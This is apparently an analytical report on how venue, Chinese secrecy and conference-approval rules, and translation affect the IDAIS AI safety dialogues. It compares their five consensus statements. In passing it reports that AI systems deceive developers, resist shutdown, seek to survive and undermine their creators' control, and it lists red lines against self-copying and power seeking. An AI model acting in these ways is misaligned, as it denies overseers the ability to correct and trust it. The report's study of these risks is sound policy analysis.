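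Under Tsinghua University's guide to conference approval, apparently from 2021, the organiser submits the topics, the timetable and every participant's name, employer, nationality and position. People in the department responsible for foreign affairs and for secrecy check the application. The university's international office then reviews it, sometimes with the propaganda department, and sends it to a higher authority. The application must reach that authority at least three months before the organiser announces the meeting, or four months if the subject is sensitive. Online and hybrid meetings use the same form, so the organiser must also list foreign speakers who join by video.

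After approval, the organiser can't normally change the theme, size, place or date. Individual talks aren't on that list, so there is some room to adapt. But AI changes quickly, and it would be hard to make a danger that first appears in June the official theme of a July conference.

The most intrusive part of the Tsinghua guide is a confidentiality pledge that the organiser signs. It includes a promise to monitor what speakers say during the meeting and promptly report any leaks or sensitive content to the university. If the subject is sensitive, Chinese speakers also need a certificate from their employer stating that their papers contain nothing secret or sensitive. The guide doesn't define "sensitive", so the organiser has to guess what a superior would consider sensitive.

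Scientific societies have similar duties. In a January 2023 notice marked not for public release, the China Association for Science and Technology made the heads of its member societies responsible for "ideological security" at international conferences. They must submit the agenda and a list of foreign guests, and put someone in charge of sensitive topics, countries and people. The association also asked them to choose topics that would increase China's influence over the international scientific agenda. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) notes that many states align research with national strategy to some degree, and that China has done so explicitly since the 2000s. The association also described conferences as a way to build openness and trust, so its officials have reasons to approve them as well as control them.

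Social scientists face more political screening. At Communication University of China, the organiser of a social science forum must find out the speakers' political leanings and the main content of their talks in advance. The university bans talks that contain "wrong political views". This is one university's rule, and it wouldn't apply to a machine learning workshop. But IDAIS covers both machine learning and how governments should regulate AI, and the second topic is closer to social science.

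### Secrets, espionage and data

Three laws affect what people can say once they are in the room.

**State secrets.** The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, defines a state secret as information affecting national security or interests that an authorised body has classified. This includes some scientific and technical information. A classified document normally carries a mark, so a professor knows not to discuss it with foreigners. The 2024 revision also covers "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Government bodies have wide discretion over what counts as a work secret. Unpublished results from an official test of an AI model might qualify, so a researcher who isn't sure has good reason not to mention them.

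The Counter-Espionage Law forbids people to steal, buy, pry into or illegally provide secrets and intelligence. A 2023 revision extended the ban to other documents, data and materials that relate to national security or interests, without defining those terms. State security officers can also inspect electronic devices. Listening to a lecture on deceptive AI isn't espionage on any normal reading of the law, but a visitor who asks how many advanced chips a laboratory owns comes closer to it, as does the colleague who answers.

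China's 2021 Data Security Law and related rules require an institution to get a government assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. The cyberspace regulator relaxed these rules in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation no longer needs an assessment if it contains no personal information or important data, and institutions can generally treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have said otherwise. The law hardly affects a conversation about red lines, but scientists who want to exchange logs of AI incidents still have to consider it.

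Institutions may restrict discussion more than the law does. In the Tsinghua pledge, the organiser agrees to keep both state secrets and the university's "internal matters" out of the conference, and a checklist includes reminding Chinese participants not to discuss internal information. Much of what scientists would like to ask each other, such as which safety tests a laboratory has stopped running, is internal information.

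### How people become careful without a ban

Much of the limiting probably happens before the meeting, when topics and guests are chosen. A Chinese partner who has to describe each topic to several offices will prefer topics that are easy to explain and guests who won't cause trouble. The Association for Science and Technology holds whoever hosts a meeting responsible for it, so if a foreign visitor says something provocative, the host has to account for it after the visitor has flown home. Considerate visitors will know this and may hold back for the host's sake.

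People also behave differently if they think someone is recording them. There is no public evidence that anyone has secretly recorded an IDAIS session in any country. But a visitor who left their usual laptop at home for fear of digital monitoring is unlikely to assume that a meeting room in China is private. Chinese participants have similar worries about foreign venues such as Ditchley Park. The Tsinghua pledge tells staff to guard against eavesdropping and never to discuss state secrets in venues provided by foreigners.

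The presence of colleagues can inhibit discussion as much as the presence of microphones. A researcher from a state laboratory may not want to contradict a director, or to sound more alarmed about Chinese models than the government does. More colleagues usually attend when the meeting is in China.

Foreigners often can't tell whether a Chinese colleague is being careful or doesn't know. At the 2026 World AI Conference, leaders of Chinese AI companies told Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society that the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that the authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin suggests in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and colleagues, that the companies hadn't heard, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that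 the planned restrictions were narrower than a general ban. The company leaders may also have known more than they wanted to tell a visitor.

Official approval can also make people more open. If a ministry has approved a programme that includes loss of control, a Chinese scientist can discuss the subject in Beijing knowing that superiors have accepted it. The same person might be less sure of the limits at an informal dinner in Venice, where no one has approved anything. This advantage covers only the approved subject, so it would disappear if the conversation moved from loss of control to the government's own use of AI.

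### What speakers said at the 2025 World AI Conference

WAIC is a good test of whether extreme risks are a forbidden subject, because its speakers are on the record and the state backs the event. Concordia AI reports that several speakers discussed such risks openly there in July 2025.

Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo, devoted one slide of a keynote speech to warning about AI that runs its own training. He argued that AI was already showing some ability to improve itself and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. This criticism applies equally to Chinese and American developers.

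At the plenary on development and safety, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the industry ministry's research institute CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Hinton and Bengio both emphasized safety in their keynote speeches, and Hinton warned about AI agents that want to survive. Eric Schmidt proposed red lines for AI in a conversation on the same stage. A foreign guest can therefore present the strongest version of the argument for AI risk to a Chinese audience at a state-backed event.

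Loss of control became an even safer subject for Chinese scientists in July 2026, when China's leader, Xi Jinping, mentioned it in his speech at WAIC. Paul Triolo, who attended, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

These speeches don't show that every part of the subject can be discussed openly. In Concordia AI's account, no speaker accused a named Chinese company of carelessness or criticised how the Chinese state uses AI. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, and its account may be selective. General warnings about future machines are also easy for a host to accept, because they blame nobody present.

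A lack of Chinese interest in a topic can look like censorship. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described "safety" mainly as security and control of information. He found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. An engineer from one of those companies who doesn't mention loss of control at a dialogue may not think it matters much, and moving the meeting to Geneva wouldn't change that.

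### Can the Chatham House Rule protect anyone?

The Chatham House Rule is a promise among participants not to identify one another. It has no legal force and doesn't bind a government that learns by other means what someone said. In China the host may already have given the authorities the guest list and the timetable. If the host has also signed a pledge like Tsinghua's, reporting a sensitive remark would break the rule but fulfil a duty to the employer.

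Guest and colleagues accept part of this. They think it is neither possible nor desirable to hide participants' names from governments, but suggest that organisers could keep some names from the public. This could help because officials may avoid someone who has become controversial, even if those officials knew about the meeting all along. Guest and colleagues give the example of Lyndon Johnson's administration, which stayed away from the Pugwash scientists for fear of attacks over contact with communists.

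Similar reasoning applies to Chinese speakers. A superior may tolerate a private doubt about policy but feel obliged to react if a foreign newspaper prints it under the speaker's name. The rule makes that less likely, so it helps protect speakers even when their superiors already know what they said. It offers much less protection to someone who needs to keep an opinion from a superior.

A foreign venue does not solve the problem either. British and Italian intelligence services can also eavesdrop, and a Chinese participant in Venice may be sitting next to a colleague who will report back to their institution. The consequences of being overheard differ more than the surveillance itself. A Canadian professor has little to fear if British officials discover that he wants a halt to AI development, while a Chinese professor who criticises Beijing could lose influence or a post.

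Organisers use the Chatham House Rule both in China and on neutral ground. During WAIC in 2025, Concordia AI and several Chinese and Western institutions held a workshop under the rule in Shanghai on early warning and coordination in an AI crisis. Concordia AI (2024) describes an earlier closed-door workshop in Singapore, also under the rule, where more than 20 specialists discussed how to test AI systems. Its published summary doesn't attribute points to individuals, and it cautions that not every participant necessarily endorsed the whole text. Wherever the meeting is held, such a summary leaves participants freer to speak than a signed consensus statement does.

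In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security, says that track II talks let people explore ideas while governments have "total deniability" about the outcome. This means a government doesn't have to defend an idea, but it doesn't protect the person who proposed the idea from the government.

### Limits that people bring with them

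| Limit | Meeting in China | Meeting abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese approval of the programme and guests | Normally needed | Not needed, though Chinese participants may need permission to travel |
| Chinese secrecy laws | Bind everyone present | Still bind Chinese participants |
| Chinese employers and colleagues | Present in larger numbers | Fewer in the room, but participants still answer to them |
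| American export controls | Apply to controlled technology | Apply in the same way |
| Company confidentiality | Applies | Applies |
| Possible surveillance by the host state | By China | By the host country |

Of the limits on open discussion, only the need to have the meeting approved disappears completely when the scientists meet outside China. The Tsinghua pledge includes instructions for staff abroad, and the exit rules of September 2026 also cover conduct abroad. A Chinese participant in Venice may feel more relaxed, but still has the same job and secrecy duties.

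Western participants' own obligations also limit discussion. Employees of companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI must follow American export law and keep unreleased models and training methods confidential. Company lawyers may do more than any Chinese official to limit discussion of exactly how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities.

Organisers also set limits. Guest and colleagues advise them to discourage technical specifics and to avoid military uses, because discussing national security encourages people to think about winning. They also warn that some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese. The ordinary Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so two people can agree that AI must be safe while one is thinking about deceptive machines and the other about leaked data. A participant who seems to be avoiding a question may have misunderstood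 it.

The location probably matters most for foreign visitors who want to talk about China itself. In London they can criticise a Chinese company or regulator without worrying about their hosts or about getting home. In Shanghai they may decide such criticism isn't worth the trouble. The location is much less likely to affect a purely technical argument about whether a model could deceive its developers.

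### How frank were the sessions?

Few IDAIS participants or organisers have publicly described how openly people spoke, and no well-known account compares the rounds in China with those abroad. The Chatham House Rule allows them to describe the atmosphere, but someone who found a session stilted has little reason to say so publicly, since that would embarrass the hosts and might keep the series from being invited back.

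Organisers and hosts tend to describe their meetings in flattering terms wherever they are held. The promise of "frank conversations across divides" in CHAI's press release comes from the Ditchley Foundation's standard description of itself. Gardels wrote that the Venice round reached the most substantive consensus so far, but he was writing in the host institute's magazine, and more about the text than the conversation. The organisers of a separate track II dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, described its discussions as "off-the-record, in-depth, and frank" in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). We can't tell from these phrases whether anyone said something that their government or employer would have disliked.

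First-hand accounts of other meetings in Shanghai are more useful. Graylin's Chinese contacts complained to him about American export controls, which fits their government's position and carries little risk. They also said they doubted the United States would honour an agreement. But developers also told him that their own government's rules were already burdensome, which is less comfortable to tell a foreigner. Graylin and colleagues don't name these people, who were talking privately, not in a formal session.

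Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes in DigiChina's forum that officials and academics used careful language on the main stage at WAIC in 2026, while smaller sessions went deeper into how to govern AI agents. The city and the laws were the same for both, so the size of the room and the audience apparently made some difference. IDAIS sessions are small and private, which should help open discussion in China as it does elsewhere.

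Ryan Hass, who takes part in the same dialogue as Edelman, says that some of its meetings seemed to make no progress and others suddenly made a lot. When he asked Edelman what had held the dialogue back, Edelman cited distrust and the state of relations between the two governments. Neither mentioned the venue, though Hass had asked about obstacles in general, not about venues.

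## Do the statements signed in China avoid any subject?

Few participants have described how openly they spoke, so the five consensus statements are the best public evidence of what participants could discuss in each round. They give little evidence that meeting in China narrows the agenda. The scientists who met in Beijing and Shanghai signed some of the series' most explicit texts on loss of control and red lines. American chip export controls and government surveillance don't appear in those texts, but they don't appear in the statements signed in Britain and Italy either.

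The responsibilities of named countries and the release of open-weight models, which could both be awkward subjects for Chinese participants, got more attention in London. It is hard to attribute this to the location, because that round also had a different date, partner and theme.

### What the scientists signed

The Ditchley statement of October 2023 is fewer than 500 words long, but it contains early versions of most later proposals. In the text CHAI published, the signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. They asked governments to act together, register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories also wanted leading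 developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund safety and governance research in at least the same proportion.

In Beijing five months later, the scientists turned the idea of red lines into a list. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
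- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines

The ban on deception protects the other four. A regulator can't enforce a rule against self-copying if the system hides that ability during tests.

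The Beijing signatories also described how to enforce the list. Each country would register large models and training runs and adopt rules that matched a global standard. International auditors would judge whether those rules were good enough, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems were safe. The signatories repeated the Ditchley request that a third of AI research spending go to safety.

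The Venice round in September 2024 focused on enforcing those red lines. The full text of its statement from IDAIS has three main proposals. National safety authorities would prepare for emergencies together, agreeing on incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response. Before deploying a model above a certain level of ability, a developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research on verification, so that one country could eventually check another's claims about its AI without learning its secrets.

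In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems already show a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. According to the organisers' summary on the IDAIS website, they asked for compulsory safety checks on developers before and after release, global red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI considered much of this familiar from earlier rounds, but saw more urgency in the claim about existing systems.

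The London statement of April 2026 is about people misusing AI, mainly for cyberattacks and biological attacks. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. In the text published by Tsinghua AIR, they asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and develop the capacity to test advanced models for hacking ability. They asked developers, with government support, to give defenders early access to new models so they can fix software before a wider release. For biology, they wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and oversight that gets stricter as models become more dangerous, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens.

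### The five texts compared

| Subject | Ditchley (2023) | Beijing (2024) | Venice (2024) | Shanghai (2025) | London (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Serious risk" from future systems | Red lines on self-copying, self-improvement and power seeking | One of two main dangers | Main subject | One clause near the end |
| Deception | Absent | Red line | Only by reference to the Beijing red lines | Main subject | Absent |
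| Weapons misuse | Terrorists and weapons of mass destruction | Red line | "Malicious use", and by reference to Beijing | Criminal misuse, in a press report | Biological attacks, in detail |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Red line on autonomous attacks | Only by reference to Beijing | Not in the summary | Main subject |
| Verification | Independent audits of developers | International audit of national rules | Detailed, including checks between states | International body to coordinate it | Each country tests models; no checks between states |
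| Binding rules | Registration, audits, shutdown | Registration, market access tied to compliance, enforceable agreements | Tests and audits; possible trade penalties | Safety checks on developers | "Legal compact" on testing and release |
| Named countries | None | None | None | None in the summary | United States and China |
| Open-weight models | Registration of open-source copies | Not named, but governments could stop dangerous models spreading | Not named | Not in the summary | Delayed release, filtered training data |
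| Military use | Absent | Not named, but red lines have no military exemption | Not named | Not in the summary | Absent; covers non-state actors only |
| Chip controls | Absent; monitoring of data centres | Absent; registration by computing power | No export controls; chips as a verification tool | Not in the summary | Absent |
| Surveillance and rights | Absent | Absent | Privacy, only in verification | Not in the summary | User privacy only |

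The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement is short, so the statement may cover subjects that the summary omits. The summary doesn't mention criminal misuse. The entry on that subject comes from Gu's report for Huanqiu, which mentions people using advanced systems for illegal ends as well as systems escaping control.

If a Chinese venue kept a subject out of the statements, that subject should appear in the three texts signed in Europe and be missing from the two signed in China. None of the eleven subjects in the table follows this pattern. Deception comes closest to the reverse. It is a red line in the Beijing statement and the main theme of the Shanghai one, while the European texts either omit it or, in Venice, cover it by referring to the Beijing statement. Such an omission does not show that the host country barred the subject.

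Sharing information about AI incidents and cyber threats is not in the table but does fit the pattern. The signatories in all three European rounds wanted better ways to do it: tracking AI incidents at Ditchley, reporting them in Venice and exchanging signs of cyber threats in London. The Beijing text has no such proposal, and neither does the organisers' summary of the Shanghai text. Even so, the subject was evidently acceptable in Shanghai that week, despite China's strict secrecy laws. The day after the Shanghai round, China's own World AI Conference released an Action Plan that proposed a global system for sharing information about threats.

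### How bold are the texts signed in China?

The Beijing signatories described the danger of AI at least as strongly as the signatories of any statement abroad. They wrote that AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The Ditchley signatories had also used the word "existential", while those in Venice and London used "catastrophic" instead.

The Beijing proposals for enforcement are more surprising, because China's government usually insists that each country should regulate AI in its own way. The scientists in Beijing proposed that international auditors judge national rules and that countries lose access to markets if their rules fell short. The Venice signatories kept market access as one possible incentive. The scientists in London wanted each leading country to develop its own ability to test models, which intrudes much less on sovereignty.

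No text signed in China criticises anything the Chinese state does. Critics could therefore say that a warning about machines is easy to sign in Beijing because it accuses no government. This is partly right, but the texts signed in Europe do not criticise the Chinese state either. The London signatories confined themselves to non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, and did not mention governments that use AI to hack each other. This fitted China's existing position. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry had asked countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.

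The Beijing red lines apply more widely than the London text. Read literally, the line on weapons covers AI that helps any "actors", including governments, to design weapons of mass destruction, and the line on cyberattacks has no exception for armed forces or intelligence services. The signatories may not have intended to restrict their own governments so broadly, but a state that accepted the Beijing text would give up more than one that accepted the London text.

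### Naming countries and delaying open-weight models

The London signatories wrote that "leading AI jurisdictions" have a particular responsibility to coordinate, and named the United States and China. None of the three earlier texts available in full names a country, although two of them were signed in Europe. The Ditchley signatories referred to "leading AI nations", which most readers would have understood to mean mainly the United States and China.

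Naming the two countries in London was a small step. The sentence treats them as equals, accuses neither, and resembles what Chinese officials often say about the duties of major powers. I see no obvious reason why scientists couldn't have signed it in Shanghai. A sentence criticising one country's conduct would have better tested whether the venue affects what scientists will sign, but none of the texts contains one.

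The request about open-weight models is more sensitive. The London signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release and, if necessary, held back. They want a "legal compact" to set these levels, because voluntary promises are not enough. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it later if someone finds a dangerous use, but nobody can recall published weights, so an open-weight model can only be controlled before release.

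The signatories recommend that developers of open-weight models remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Users can often remove safety measures added after training, but they can get less help from a model that never learned how to modify a pathogen. The signatories admit that filtering alone won't be a lasting solution, but they expect it to slow the spread of dangerous abilities while researchers develop something better.

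Rules of this kind would burden China, where many leading developers publish their weights, more than the American companies that keep their best models closed. Dong explains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* why a reasonable rule may still meet suspicion. If Americans use talk of risk to shut out competitors, Chinese readers have trouble telling a genuine warning from a commercial one. Tests based on American closed models look to Beijing as if they serve American companies. A safety promise that outsiders can't check does little to reassure Washington.

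Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the London text anyway, and Zhang's institute, part of a public university in Beijing, put the full statement on its website in both languages. The English word for open-weight releases is "irreversible", and the Chinese wording is, if anything, more vivid, with a phrase meaning that a model can't be recalled once it is out. The scientists agreed on the request in London, but its publication in Beijing is good evidence that a Chinese scientist can support the idea openly in China, at least after the government has begun to worry about the same models.

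The earlier texts also make it hard to attribute this request to the venue. At Ditchley, the signatories wanted governments to register open-source copies of powerful models. In Beijing they dropped the explicit reference but still wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", which would presumably include models that anyone can download. The Venice statement, signed outside China, doesn't mention open models either. Some of the Chinese company heads who signed in Beijing may have preferred the vaguer wording, or perhaps nobody thought the point needed repeating.

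### Do the Chinese versions leave anything out?

A statement could satisfy both sides by meaning different things in English and Chinese. CHAI published the Ditchley text in both languages, and Tsinghua AIR did the same for Venice, as it later did for London. The versions match closely, with a few differences:

| Round | English | Chinese, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | AI "may" pose an existential risk | AI "will" pose an existential risk |
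| Ditchley | AI could "disempower existing institutions" | AI could weaken "existing social mechanisms" |
| Ditchley | Developers should satisfy regulators | Developers must obtain regulators' approval |
| Venice | Many experts expect such systems "imminently" | Many expect them "sooner" |
| London | Countries should develop "domestic" testing capacity | Countries should develop "independent" testing capacity |
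| London | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives at stake |

Most of these look like ordinary translation problems. The London figures are almost certainly a mistake, since Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and translators often get the zeros wrong. A censor would have little reason to lower the financial cost while raising the number of deaths. The Chinese version of the Ditchley text is the stronger one on existential risk and regulation.

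The change from "institutions" to "social mechanisms" could be political caution, because a warning that AI might disempower China's institutions would come close to a warning about the Communist Party's hold on power. Or the translator may have wanted a more natural phrase. Either way, the scientists signed that text in England, so a Chinese audience can affect a statement's wording wherever the meeting is held.

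A footnote in the London text has more practical importance because it defines non-state actors differently in English and Chinese. In English, they are individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In Chinese, they are people or groups acting without a government's authorisation. If a private company hacks for an intelligence service, the English definition seems to cover it because it is non-governmental, but the Chinese definition excludes it because it has a government's authorisation. American prosecutors have charged employees of private Chinese companies with this sort of hacking. Officials who tried to turn the statement into an agreement would have to settle which definition applied.

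The passage on testing uses the Chinese word *zizhu* for "independent", which Chinese officials use for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners. The word fits Dong's point about American tests, because a country that distrusts another's evaluations will want its own. It also makes the proposal easier to support in Beijing without changing what the scientists are asking for.

The comparison also casts some doubt on whether the Venice round took its theme from the Chinese report of July 2024. Nine months before that report, the Ditchley signatories had written that "AI safety is a global public good", so the theme could have come from either source. The Chinese version of that sentence used a looser phrase, roughly "the common interest of the whole world", while the Venice translators used the standard economic term.

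### What is missing from all the texts?

None of the four full texts deals with military AI as a subject, American export controls on chips, or governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens. The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement doesn't mention them either.

None of the statements takes a position on whether the United States should stop China buying advanced chips, probably the most divisive question about AI between the two governments. The scientists were willing to discuss computing power as a means of controlling AI. At Ditchley they wanted governments to monitor large data centres, and in Beijing they wanted registration to depend partly on how much computing power a training run used. In Venice they suggested that mechanisms on AI chips might one day help countries verify each other's claims.

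The word "rights" doesn't appear in any of the full texts, even the one from Venice, which was signed by Mary Robinson, a former United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights. The Venice signatories wanted verification methods that protect privacy, but mainly to keep the secrets of companies and states. The London signatories asked for safeguards for users' privacy because their statement also recommends identity checks and monitoring for misuse. Those measures could help a government watch people who use AI, but the signatories didn't discuss that danger further.

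The Beijing red line on power seeking covers AI that gathers power for itself, but not a president, party or company that uses obedient AI to take control of a country. The Ditchley signatories came close to this subject when they warned that even aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, could disempower institutions. They proposed nothing specific to prevent it, and the later full texts don't return to the subject.

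The scientists have also never called for a general halt to developing more capable AI. The Venice signatories came closest when they proposed, as a long-term measure, an international regime to prevent models that could cause a global catastrophe.

Some of these gaps have an innocent explanation. The series is about catastrophic risks, and scientists who want to prevent an AI from escaping control may see no reason to argue about trade policy. Military AI is harder to exclude on those grounds because it could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A complete official ban on the topic can't explain why the scientists left it out, since the Chinese foreign ministry's 2023 initiative asked all countries, and major powers in particular, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly.

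Pressure from employers and critics at home could also explain why the texts leave out surveillance and export controls. Comparing Beijing with Venice wouldn't reveal this, because participants are under that pressure in both places.

### Signing is different from speaking

A consensus statement contains only what every signatory was willing to support in public, so it is a poor record of what they discussed. The scientists could have argued about export controls for an afternoon in Beijing and left them out of the statement because two people objected. They could also have avoided the subject in London without anyone noticing. Neither statement would mention export controls, so a reader couldn't tell from the omission whether the subject had been discussed.

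People who dislike a text can also decline to sign it. Tsinghua AIR counted more than 30 experts at the Beijing round, while 24 people signed, and some of those at Ditchley didn't sign either. Some of those who didn't sign may have been observers, or may have had employers who don't allow signatures. But if the people who disagreed most were also the least likely to sign, a text can appear to have the support of everyone present when it reflects only the signatories' views.

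The Beijing statement is also shorter, at about 600 words, while the London statement has more than twice as many. The London signatories therefore had room to add a sentence on user privacy or name two countries without dropping anything. A minor subject's absence from a short text is weak evidence that the scientists weren't free to discuss it.

### Why five rounds can't isolate the effect of place

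AI changed quickly over the two and a half years of the rounds, and their subjects followed the news. In 2025, deceptive AI was a common worry well beyond Shanghai. Two months after that round, more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts called for "clear and verifiable red lines" as the UN General Assembly opened in New York, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, made a similar case and cited models that had behaved deceptively or resisted being shut down. The Shanghai signatories were part of this international discussion, and their location doesn't explain why they chose that theme.

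The date of the London meeting may also explain its theme. The scientists met in April 2026, during widespread alarm over AI models that could hack into important software, and noted that such models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. That July, the two main elements of the London theme also appeared in an official text in Shanghai, the chair's statement from the World AI Conference. The statement, published by Jiemian, warned of AI threats to critical infrastructure and, according to Tsinghua CISS, called for more cooperation against terrorists and extremists who abuse AI.

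The partner organizations changed with the location. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner for the 2025 round, was already testing models for deception and self-copying, which may have influenced that round's choice of subject. Oxford's AI governance institute was the partner in London. A host can also influence a statement by choosing the agenda and guests, and readers can't tell from the statements alone whether a partner did so because of its research interests or its government.

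Even without these complications, five texts would be too few to show that place matters. If place made no difference, a subject that appears in three of the five texts would miss both Chinese texts one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three texts out of five and only one of them is the set signed in Europe. The chance is three in ten for a subject in two texts, as open-weight models appear to be, and three in five for a subject in only one, as named countries appear to be. Researchers often want the chance of such a coincidence to be below one in twenty before they take a pattern seriously. No subject can meet that standard with two Chinese texts and three European ones, and someone who checks a dozen subjects may well find such a pattern by luck.

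That calculation treats the texts as independent, but the Venice statement relies on the Beijing one. The Beijing signatories promised to build on their list of red lines at later rounds. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers described the Venice round as an effort to enforce those red lines, and the Venice signatories cited them instead of writing new ones. So a subject can be missing from a later text because the scientists had already dealt with it. For example, the Venice statement covers cyberattacks only by reference, which is not evidence that meeting in Italy discouraged discussion of them.

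Better evidence would have to separate place from the other causes. Some of it would be fairly easy to collect:

- **Dated drafts.** If the organisers' first draft mentioned open-weight models and the sentence disappeared after a Chinese partner saw it, that would suggest the partner's influence. If the first draft never mentioned them, the choice of theme is a more likely reason.
- **A confidential questionnaire after every round.** The organisers could ask participants whether they had held back, what they wanted to add and who they feared would object. Answers from people who attended in both China and Europe would be the most useful, since the same person would be comparing the two.
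- **A round in China on the London subject.** If the scientists met in Beijing to discuss cyberattacks, and again named both countries and asked for dangerous open-weight releases to be delayed, the venue could hardly be what kept those requests out of the earlier Chinese texts. If the requests disappeared, the drafts would help to show why.
- **Statements by separate groups.** Western and Chinese scientists could each write a text on the same subject before they met. Anything that was in both drafts but missing from the joint statement would point to a problem with signing together, wherever the meeting was.

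A proper experiment would give two similar groups the same draft in the same month, one group in Shanghai and the other in Singapore. Few senior scientists would have time for that, and the groups would still have different personalities. The drafts of the signed statements are a more realistic place to start, because the organisers presumably still have them. They could publish the changes without names after a few years, although with only two or three dozen people at each round, participants might still guess who asked for what.

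## Are military AI and chip controls discussed only outside China?

Both are also discussed inside China. In October 2025, American and Chinese experts met in Beijing for four days to discuss semiconductors and other topics, and published recommendations on export controls. Military AI is more closely tied to venues outside China, because the main unofficial dialogue on it meets in third countries. But according to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding about it in Shenzhen in November 2026.

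The IDAIS statements leave out military AI and chip controls whether the scientists signed them in China or elsewhere. Other talks between the two countries are therefore a better test of whether meeting in China rules out discussing these subjects.

| Talks | Place | Subject | Participants | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since October 2019 | Third countries; online during the pandemic | AI in national security | Experts and former officials | Glossary of terms, research reports |
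| Official talks, May 2024 | Geneva | AI risks and governance | American technical experts, Chinese diplomats | Separate accounts by each government |
| Crisis workshop, July 2025 | Shanghai | Early warning and coordination in an AI crisis | Concordia AI with Chinese and Western institutions | Subject and organisers, but not who said what |
| Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | Beijing | Chips, AI, 5G and 6G | Experts, business people and former officials | Signed-off agreement with both delegations listed |
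| Official talks, September 2026 | United States | AI, within trade talks | Economic officials | Short official announcements |
| Trump–Xi meeting, November 2026 | Shenzhen | Military AI, trade | The two presidents | An American account |

### Military AI in third countries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) had held 14 rounds of their dialogue by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the Tsinghua team.

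The idea for a US-China dialogue on AI and national security came out of a conference in China. Xiao Qian of CISS described this in a public webinar, which Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) records in an automated and sometimes garbled transcript. In July 2019, Tsinghua's annual peace forum included a session on AI. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked a former vice foreign minister, evidently Fu Ying, whether the two countries could hold such a dialogue. The first round followed in October. The webinar's moderator also mentioned "early conversations in Beijing", which could mean the forum or the first round.

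The two teams have since met regularly "in neutral countries", according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024). Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Joe Biden, used the looser but more accurate phrase "third countries" in the webinar. He said the next round would take place beside the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The thirteenth round was in Dubai. Germany belongs to NATO and the United Arab Emirates hosts American forces, so neither is neutral in its alliances.

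Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race in which each country builds up military AI because it sees the other doing so, until they drift into a war neither wanted. The two governments had little trust in each other and little contact on this subject. He said the founders chose a bilateral format because they believed useful norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and spread from there. They also agreed to keep the talks private, and published nothing for the first few years.

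Meserole didn't explain the choice of third countries in the same way. A likely reason for meeting there is that people who know how their country plans to use weapons don't want to take that knowledge to the rival's capital, and their former employers don't want them to either. The funders were also independent of the two governments: the Berggruen Institute, which later hosted the IDAIS round in Venice, and Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation.

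According to Xiao, the experts discussed how AI systems identify targets, whether their use complies with international law, what data they are trained on and how to make them safe. They also looked for ways to reduce the risks at each stage of a system's life. Three methods seem to have helped them do this with people they had little reason to trust.

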